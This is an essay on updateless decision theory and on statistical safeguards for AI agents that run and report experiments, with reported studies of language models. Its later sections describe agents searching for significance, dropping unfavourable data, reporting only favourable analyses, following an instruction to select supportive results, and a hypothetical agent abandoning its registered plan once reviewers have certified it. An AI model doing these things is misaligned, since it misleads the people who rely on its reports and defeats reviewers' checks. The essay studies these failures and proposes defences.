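Demski's *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025, starts with an AI that has to learn human values. (In May 2026, LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* listed no later proposal.) The AI thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and will find out which within seconds of starting up. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies. The best policy is to find out what humans value and then make it, which is worth 95 on average. Always making rainbows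 is worth 50 on average.

Now suppose that people who value rainbows care just as much about what the AI would have made if humans had valued puppies, and that people who value puppies care in the same way about the other case. The values become:

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
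| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless AI would make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

Demski's remedy treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. If they can, it picks the policy with the largest product of their gains over that fallback. In this example, any change that benefits one hypothesis harms the other, so the AI keeps to the fallback and makes what humans value. The fallback takes account of all the evidence, but the AI still chooses its policy in advance. By the complete class theorem, the policy is also best under some prior. Here that prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, instead of the actual 50%. At 9/19, making what humans value just ties with always making rainbows.

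A reader objected that if human values extend to both worlds equally, always making rainbows is the right answer. Demski replied that the 50% represents uncertainty about values that are in fact one or the other, and that the AI should do well according to the true values, whichever they are. Demski compared this to a frequentist looking for an unbiased estimator. The comparison is good because Demski and the frequentist both want a guarantee that holds for every value of the unknown, not only on average over a prior.

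The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. No change can then benefit both, so the largest possible product of gains is zero, and the AI has no reason to choose a change even if it would benefit all the other hypotheses and leave those two unaffected. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, where the set of hypotheses can be extremely broad.

### What training selects

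Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy to raise its average reward per episode. This average covers everything the system might observe, so the goal of training resembles an updateless agent's. The trained policy may still act as if it updates, because the best policy does so when payoffs are separable. If the reward depends on the policy itself, the policy that results depends heavily on the training method.

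Value-based methods learn how much reward each action tends to bring. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* recounts that James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse proved in 2021 that these methods can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if no other action looks better while everyone expects the agent to follow that policy.

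Taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable. Suppose the open box contains $1 and the closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone. A learner that usually takes only the closed box gets $10, but when it experiments by taking both, it gets $11. So it learns to take both. The predictor then stops filling the closed box, and the learner ends up with $1.

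Comparing whole policies gives a different result. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, and a perfect predictor fills the box equally often, the average reward is

10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p,

which is highest when p is 1. Standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, also miss this unless they allow for the predictor's response. They estimate how the reward varies with the agent's own action, and therefore register only the extra $1 from taking both boxes. So training can have an updateless goal and still use a method that leads away from it.

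The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this trap, but it had nothing to learn about the problem, so its success does not address Demski's worry about learning which problem an agent faces.

Researchers can also build environments that reward an agent for what it would have done if its history had been different. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that runs a simulation to check whether the agent would have taken the same action if all its earlier rewards had been zero. The agent gets +1 if so and −1 if not, so it does well by ignoring its past rewards when it chooses actions.

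During training, the branches that don't occur in one episode usually occur in others. If an agent plays counterfactual mugging in thousands of episodes, about half the tosses land tails, and a policy of paying earns its reward in those episodes. If the agent faces only a single toss after training and it has landed heads, paying brings no return.

A chatbot's replies can also be policies without involving forgone branches. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Those other senders are real people, and an updating agent that cannot tell who sent the message would do the same calculation. If one sender in a thousand would use the answer to do harm 5,000 times as great as the benefit to each of the others, the updating agent would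 refuse, as would an agent choosing a policy.

### Tests of language models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

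When the researchers did not mention similarity, eight of the models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Six of the eight (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels.

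The researchers explain the common pattern with a simple model. Let b be the chance that the other player will switch if you do. If cooperating costs you $1 and gives the other player $2, switching to defection saves you $1 but loses you $2b on average, so mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2. The AI models' written reasoning often fits this account. At high similarity, up to 96% of it included the idea that similar players will choose alike, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent.

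But the models did not always respond to the similarity score itself. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In other tests, Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise.

These experiments involve copies and near-copies of the player, not outcomes that could have happened but didn't. The models choose before they observe anything about how the game has turned out, so both updateless agents and updating agents that follow evidential decision theory would cooperate.

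The same is true of most questions in a dataset Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Opus 4.7. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. In comments under the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, people who worked on the dataset explain that functional decision theory nearly always gives the same answers as evidential decision theory on these questions, so the trend fits either theory. Only a few questions, including counterfactual mugging, separate updating from updateless choice.

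Excluding questions about general attitudes, there were 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Updating and updateless versions of evidential theory recommend the same answer on 13 of these and differ on only two, which is too few to tell whether the model leans towards updateless choice. The dataset's makers tentatively plan to add questions that measure this separately.

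## Statistical rules for AI agents that run and report experiments

AI agents built on language models now choose experiments, decide when to stop collecting data and write up the results. Anyone who builds such an agent must decide how it should treat outcomes that did not occur, because other people may rely on its conclusions without seeing how it reached them.

### One comparison, three agents

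Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new version of a program is better than the old one. The agent runs both versions on the same tasks and counts only the decisive tasks, which exactly one version solves. If the versions are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning any decisive task. The rival hypothesis, chosen in advance, is that the new version has a 65% chance. The agent checks the results after every ten decisive tasks and may stop at any time. After five batches, the new version has won 33 tasks and the old one 17.

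Developers could build this agent in three ways:

| | Must record | May ignore | Can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-respecting agent | All the data, the model and the prior | Its stopping rule, if this depends only on the recorded data | Probabilities that are accurate on average over the prior |
| Fixed-plan agent | The stopping rule, registered in advance, and every comparison it tried | Anyone's prior | At most 5% false alarms if it keeps to the plan |
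| Anytime-valid agent | Each bet, before the batch it applies to, and every comparison it tried | Its reason for stopping | At most 5% false alarms whenever it stops |

The likelihood-respecting agent calculates that the results are 1.3³³ × 0.7¹⁷, or about 13.4, times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under equality. If it started with even odds, it is now 93% sure that the new version is better. It can stop here or continue without changing its method. But if it stopped because it noticed that the old version usually solves the remaining tasks, the recorded data would be incomplete and the stopping rule would matter. The agent should probably log the rule in any case. Fletcher notes that people who think evidence depends on how an experiment ended need to know the rule to repeat the experiment.

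The fixed-plan agent registered five analyses, using Pocock's significance level of 0.0158 for each. The two-sided p-value is 0.033, so it reports no significant difference. It has no planned analyses left. A sixth batch might be easy to run and informative, but adding it would break the guarantee on the false positive rate.

The anytime-valid agent has been betting on the 65% hypothesis, and its capital has grown from 1 to 13.4. It needs 20 to declare a difference, so it runs another batch of ten tasks. If the new version wins seven of them, the capital rises to 28.8 and the agent can stop.

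The likelihood ratio is also 28.8 at that point. The two agents get the same number because the likelihood ratio between two exact hypotheses is an e-value, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains. The numbers would differ if the agent ran the two versions on different tasks, because "equally good" would then cover every possible shared success rate and a typical Bayes factor would not be an e-value.

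### Who relies on the report

A user who shares the agent's prior can use the 93% posterior directly. A reviewer who thinks that only one new version in ten is this much better would get 60% from the same results. The agent should report the likelihood ratio separately so that readers can combine it with their own priors. It should also explain any default priors it uses. De Heide and Grünwald regard default priors as tools for inference at least as much as beliefs, and recommend stating which inferences each one suits.

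A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the record it is computed from, and a reviewer who suspects selective reporting may not know what the agent left out. Knowing the error rate of the whole procedure, from the user's prompt to the final conclusion, would help. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, treats an agent's verdict as a statistical test whose false alarm and detection rates are unknown. A reviewer can estimate both rates by running the agent on many simulated data sets, some with an effect and some without.

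### Reporting the best of many analyses

Now suppose the tasks fall into 20 categories, with ten decisive tasks in each. The new version wins nine of ten in one category, five of ten in 15 categories, and four of ten in the other four, so it wins half overall. The agent reports only the category with nine wins. That result is 7.4 times as probable if the new version wins 65% of tasks as it is if the two versions are equal.

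A frequentist objects to searching through 20 categories, as with the company that tested twenty drugs, because even if the versions are equally good, at least one category will show nine or more wins about 19% of the time.

A Bayesian objects that the agent has discarded 190 of its 200 results. Suppose the new version is better in exactly one category, and each category is equally likely to be the one. The likelihood ratio for the complete data is then the average of the 20 separate ratios, which is about 0.9, so the data don't support this hypothesis. The anytime-valid agent can use the same average, because an average of e-values is also an e-value, while the largest of them generally is not.

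The likelihood principle therefore does not justify this kind of report. It allows an agent to ignore outcomes that did not occur, but the results for the other 19 categories did occur. The same applies if the agent analyses one data set in many ways and publishes only a summary of the analysis it prefers. Readers then have neither the data nor a model chosen independently of the results.

### Whether agents search for significance

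Some agents do this in practice. Experimenters at Meta use one to analyse A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that in "a number of sessions" the agent suggested tricks such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users invited this, for example by asking whether any seven-day period had a significant result. Daley and colleagues give no rate, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. They now audit completed sessions for searches for significant results, for exclusions made after the fact, and for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

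In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 240 randomised experiments each, in which the treatment had no effect. The models had ten rounds to revise their analysis and saw the estimate and p-value each time. They ended with a significant result in 11.1% of experiments, compared with the nominal 5%. The analyses they chose before seeing any results were already significant in 7.5%, so revising them accounts for only a little over half of the excess.

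In Liu's study, agents examined 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, then judged whether their own forecast would beat the historical average. When no predictor worked, four agents still expected to beat the average in 16% to 44% of 110 data sets. A conventional test that corrected for multiple comparisons gave a false alarm in 8%. The agents had received no significance level, so these rates reflect how much evidence they chose to require. Liu then told three of them to report success only if they would reject the absence of predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried:

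| | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with the rule | Detections without the rule | Detections with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A one-sentence instruction eliminated most of the false alarms, but the agents varied widely in how many real effects they missed as a result. Opus detected 45% of the real effects, slightly more than the roughly 39% that a conventional test with a similar false alarm rate would have detected. Sol and Terra became far more cautious than the instruction required. A conventional test with a 1% false alarm rate would have detected about 25% of the effects.

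A sentence about earlier research also changed the verdicts. In a separate set of simulations, Opus reported success in 32% of cases after reading that such forecasts were very unlikely to work, and in 61% after reading that research indicated a real signal. For Terra, the figures were 34% and 87%. A Bayesian should also be more willing to believe in a signal that was probable beforehand, so this is not necessarily a mistake. But the verdict then combines the evidence with a prior, and a reader who takes the same earlier research into account again will count it twice.

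Agents with opposing beliefs can reach opposing conclusions even when they aren't told to cheat. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned agents a belief about one of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. The two sides' results were almost identical at first, diverged over ten rounds, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report.

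Reviewers could not have corrected this by reading the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. Miao and colleagues propose publishing an m-value as well, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would support a claim at least as extreme. Frequentists already consider data that might have been observed, and the m-value adds analyses that might have been run.

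Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question but found that a stated belief made little difference. One possible reason is that their agents did not have to choose a single analysis as their result. An explicit instruction to select results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code. It reached a supportive verdict in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 in 20, though the share of its estimates that were significant in the favoured direction rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex went from 3 supportive verdicts in 20 to 5 in 20. Twelve of Claude Code's plans under this instruction contained no rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and at least ten of those runs ended with a supportive one. With only 20 runs per condition, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it favours registering the decision rule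 as well as the analysis.

None of these controlled studies tests optional stopping, because the agents could not decide how much data to collect. No one seems to have a good measure of how often an agent ends an experiment early because the results look favourable. The nearest evidence comes from a study of information searches, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026). Agents with a failing source rarely stopped to answer, even after judging five results useless, and stating a budget mostly moved the stopping point to the deadline. This suggests that agents' assessments of evidence are only weakly linked to their decisions to stop, but these agents were not running statistical experiments.

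### How closely stated beliefs follow Bayes' rule

The likelihood-respecting agent's promise also depends on getting the posterior right. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models with up to about 15 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They compared the change in each model's odds between two options with the change its own likelihoods implied. The correlation was positive for every model and generally higher for larger ones, reaching 0.74. But every model changed its odds too little. Across ten models of different sizes, the slope of actual against implied change in log-odds ranged from about 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would be correct. With a slope of 0.48, an agent would treat the program comparison's likelihood ratio of 13.4 as if it were about 3.5, and would be 78% sure instead of 93%.

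Newer models can do much better when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes and experiments so that models could not rely on memorised facts, then compared the models' beliefs with the exact posterior. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the correct posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With tools for running code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

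A Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the next observation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated this condition. This matters for optional stopping because the limit on how often Bayes factors mislead comes from the same property. An agent whose beliefs drift in a predictable direction could reach a desired conclusion by repeatedly querying itself.

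Developers can avoid much of this by having ordinary code calculate the posterior. Meta's agent already works this way. The language model chooses which procedures to run, and code produces every reported number. But the agent suggested removing unfavourable days, so reliable arithmetic does not prevent a biased choice of what to calculate.

### Separating the agent from the judge

He and colleagues let an agent keep learning from its results but required it to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes, so the outcomes could influence only the analysis of later batches. This reduced the false alarm rate from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the level of the models' first analyses. The reduction depended on fixing the analyses in advance. When He and colleagues applied the same analyses to the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between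 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

In the program comparison, the agent could improve how it scores tasks between batches, but could not rescore a batch after seeing which version had won. An agent that may stop at any time would also need an anytime-valid test, because the confidence intervals used by He and colleagues are valid after a number of batches fixed in advance.

*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) combines the two protections. An agent proposes rules for ranking stocks, and a program it cannot alter bets on each rule using only returns from after the proposal. The capital required for acceptance takes into account every rule the agent has ever submitted. In tests on ten years of Chinese stock prices, a language model proposed the rules, and the program accepted an average of 11.7 per run that were too weak to cover trading costs. Three laxer judges accepted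 between 37 and 78 such rules. When Qu and colleagues counted only returns from after acceptance, the program's advantage was a factor of 2.6 to 4.9. The language model may have been trained on some of this price history, which would weaken the guarantee in these tests.

However, the check took about 500 trading days to accept a good rule, and the resulting portfolio had a worse return for its risk than one built without such a check. An error guarantee therefore does not necessarily lead to good investment decisions.

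### Sequential tests of AI models

People who evaluate AI models face the same choices, since each additional test costs money. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when its estimate is precise enough, typically when a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 attempts each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

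Stopping for precision is less worrying than stopping for a favourable score, but it can still miss rare events. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. When measured performance is below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. The nine evaluations did not test this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately. The method also requires random task order and interchangeable observations within each group. Its prior for individual tasks depends on the data, so the usual likelihood argument for ignoring the stopping rule does not strictly apply, and the comparison with full runs is better support for the method.

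Other evaluators use bets. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) ranks models with e-processes. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models understand price charts, uses an anytime-valid method because evaluators often stop when the budget runs out or a provider withdraws a model. It bets on whole episodes because results within an episode are not independent, so separate bets would exaggerate the evidence. Qu and colleagues also mention two 2026 systems that require an agent's changes to itself to pass an anytime-valid test. There is much less evidence on sequential monitoring of deployed AI systems, and there seems to be no solid field study of its error rates.

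### Evidence, action and certification

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) separates the likelihood ratio that represents the evidence, the guarantee that holds under optional stopping, and the threshold for a decision. An agent that runs experiments needs a similar separation, but the guarantee has to cover the agent as well as its test.

The likelihood principle is a reasonable rule for reporting evidence. The agent publishes the complete data, the model and the likelihood ratio, and keeps its prior separate. It also publishes its stopping rule and a log of every analysis, because other readers may need them.

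The agent should weigh consequences when deciding what to do, including whether to stop a study. Suppose that switching to a better version of the program gains 1 unit and switching to one that is no better loses 2. If the new version has a 93% probability of being better, switching after five batches has an expected gain of about 0.79, even though neither the fixed-plan agent nor the anytime-valid agent can yet declare a difference. The reviewer who arrived at 60% would expect to lose about 0.21 by switching. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists cost, safety and the value of other research among the reasons to end a study, and notes that a Bayesian agent still needs someone to specify its model and utilities.

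Reviewers need error rates to certify the system. They can measure these by running the complete agent, with its usual prompts and tools, on data with and without real effects. Precise estimates require many runs. With 110 data sets, Liu could only narrow Opus's false alarm rate under the 5% rule to between 1% and 8%. The results also apply only to prompts like those tested, since one added sentence can change the verdicts.

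Reviewers who certify an agent evaluate its policy, including what it would do with data it never receives in use. This can give the agent a reason to keep to its registered plan. Suppose reviewers decide how far to trust an agent by testing copies of it, and the real agent then narrowly misses significance in its last experiment. An updating agent that cares only about getting its result accepted may abandon the plan, because the reviewers have already made their decision. An updateless agent with the same goal would keep to the plan if a disposition to abandon it would have made the copies fail the test. This argument is an extrapolation from counterfactual mugging, not a result from the statistical literature, and it assumes the copies behave as the real agent would.
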